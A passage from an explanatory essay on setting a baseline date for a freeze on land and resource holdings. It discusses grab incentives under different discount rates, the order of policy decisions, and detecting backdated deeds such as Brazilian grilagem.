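The table may overstate how well the reset restrains patient parties. It sets the cost of a grab at 60 per cent of permanent value, which is 12 years' income to a party that discounts at 5 per cent but 60 years' income to one that discounts at 1 per cent. If a grab costs both parties 12 years' income, the reset deters neither, because both value 50 years of possession at more than that.

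How much A or B gives up to make a grab matters more than any of these details. If that amount fell from 0.6 to 0.1, as if they only had to file a form, a year-10 grab would bring a net gain under every rule except the baselines at year 0 and year 10.

### The order of decisions

The builders should settle the following before they announce anything, in roughly this order:

1. Which kinds of holding does the freeze cover, and for which past dates could anyone establish who held them? This rules out some dates at once.
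2. Which places are already in dispute? These need a judge, and a rule that nothing either side does in the meantime will help its case.
3. What is the baseline for everything else? It should fall before the first serious talk of a freeze, which in the example means about year 8.
4. How far back will the judges hear claims about older seizures, and by which period's rules? This is B's chance to recover its 10 units. Somebody also has to pay for rehousing the families who live there.
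5. How will the AI give out whatever nobody holds?
6. Who can correct mistakes later, and when?

The builders set the baseline before they hear claims about old seizures because new grabs are more urgent. Making B wait a few years for a hearing is unfair, but back rent can compensate B for the delay, whereas a rush can use up 60 units' worth of effort in two years. But the rule for unclaimed land can't wait until after the baseline is announced. If the builders publish a baseline and say nothing about the other 100 units, people will reasonably guess that already being on that land might help them claim it.

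### Signs of a bad choice

Nobody should gain anything from a claim made after the baseline date. If filings or fences multiply anyway, people probably expect the date to move, or expect to gain from the rule for unclaimed land. A rise in the price of copper could also increase claims, so the builders should compare the region with similar land outside the freeze, much as the Phoenix Islands researchers compared two sets of fishing grounds.

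Backdated documents are the other risk. Nobody can seize land before a date that has already passed, but people can forge deeds to show that they did. In Brazil, land fraud is called *grilagem*, from the word for cricket, because forgers supposedly shut new deeds in a box with crickets until the paper looked old. The 55 per cent of the world's land without official records is the easiest target, since no registry entry would contradict the forgery. The builders could copy every land registry on the day of the announcement and closely examine any document that surfaces later. They would also have to let neighbours testify, or the check would mostly hurt honest families whose only proof is a letter kept at home.

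The builders can use lobbying over the date to decide what to investigate. In the example, moving the baseline from year 4 to year 6 gains A 10 units, while moving it from year 6 to year 9 gains A nothing. If two parties fight hard over a particular year, something probably changed hands around then. The fight doesn't show who was in the wrong, because B would lobby as hard as A, but it suggests that the choice of date would settle a case that a judge ought to hear. The builders could then move that land to the disputed list. If A and B both lobby for a later date, the builders should check what is still unclaimed.
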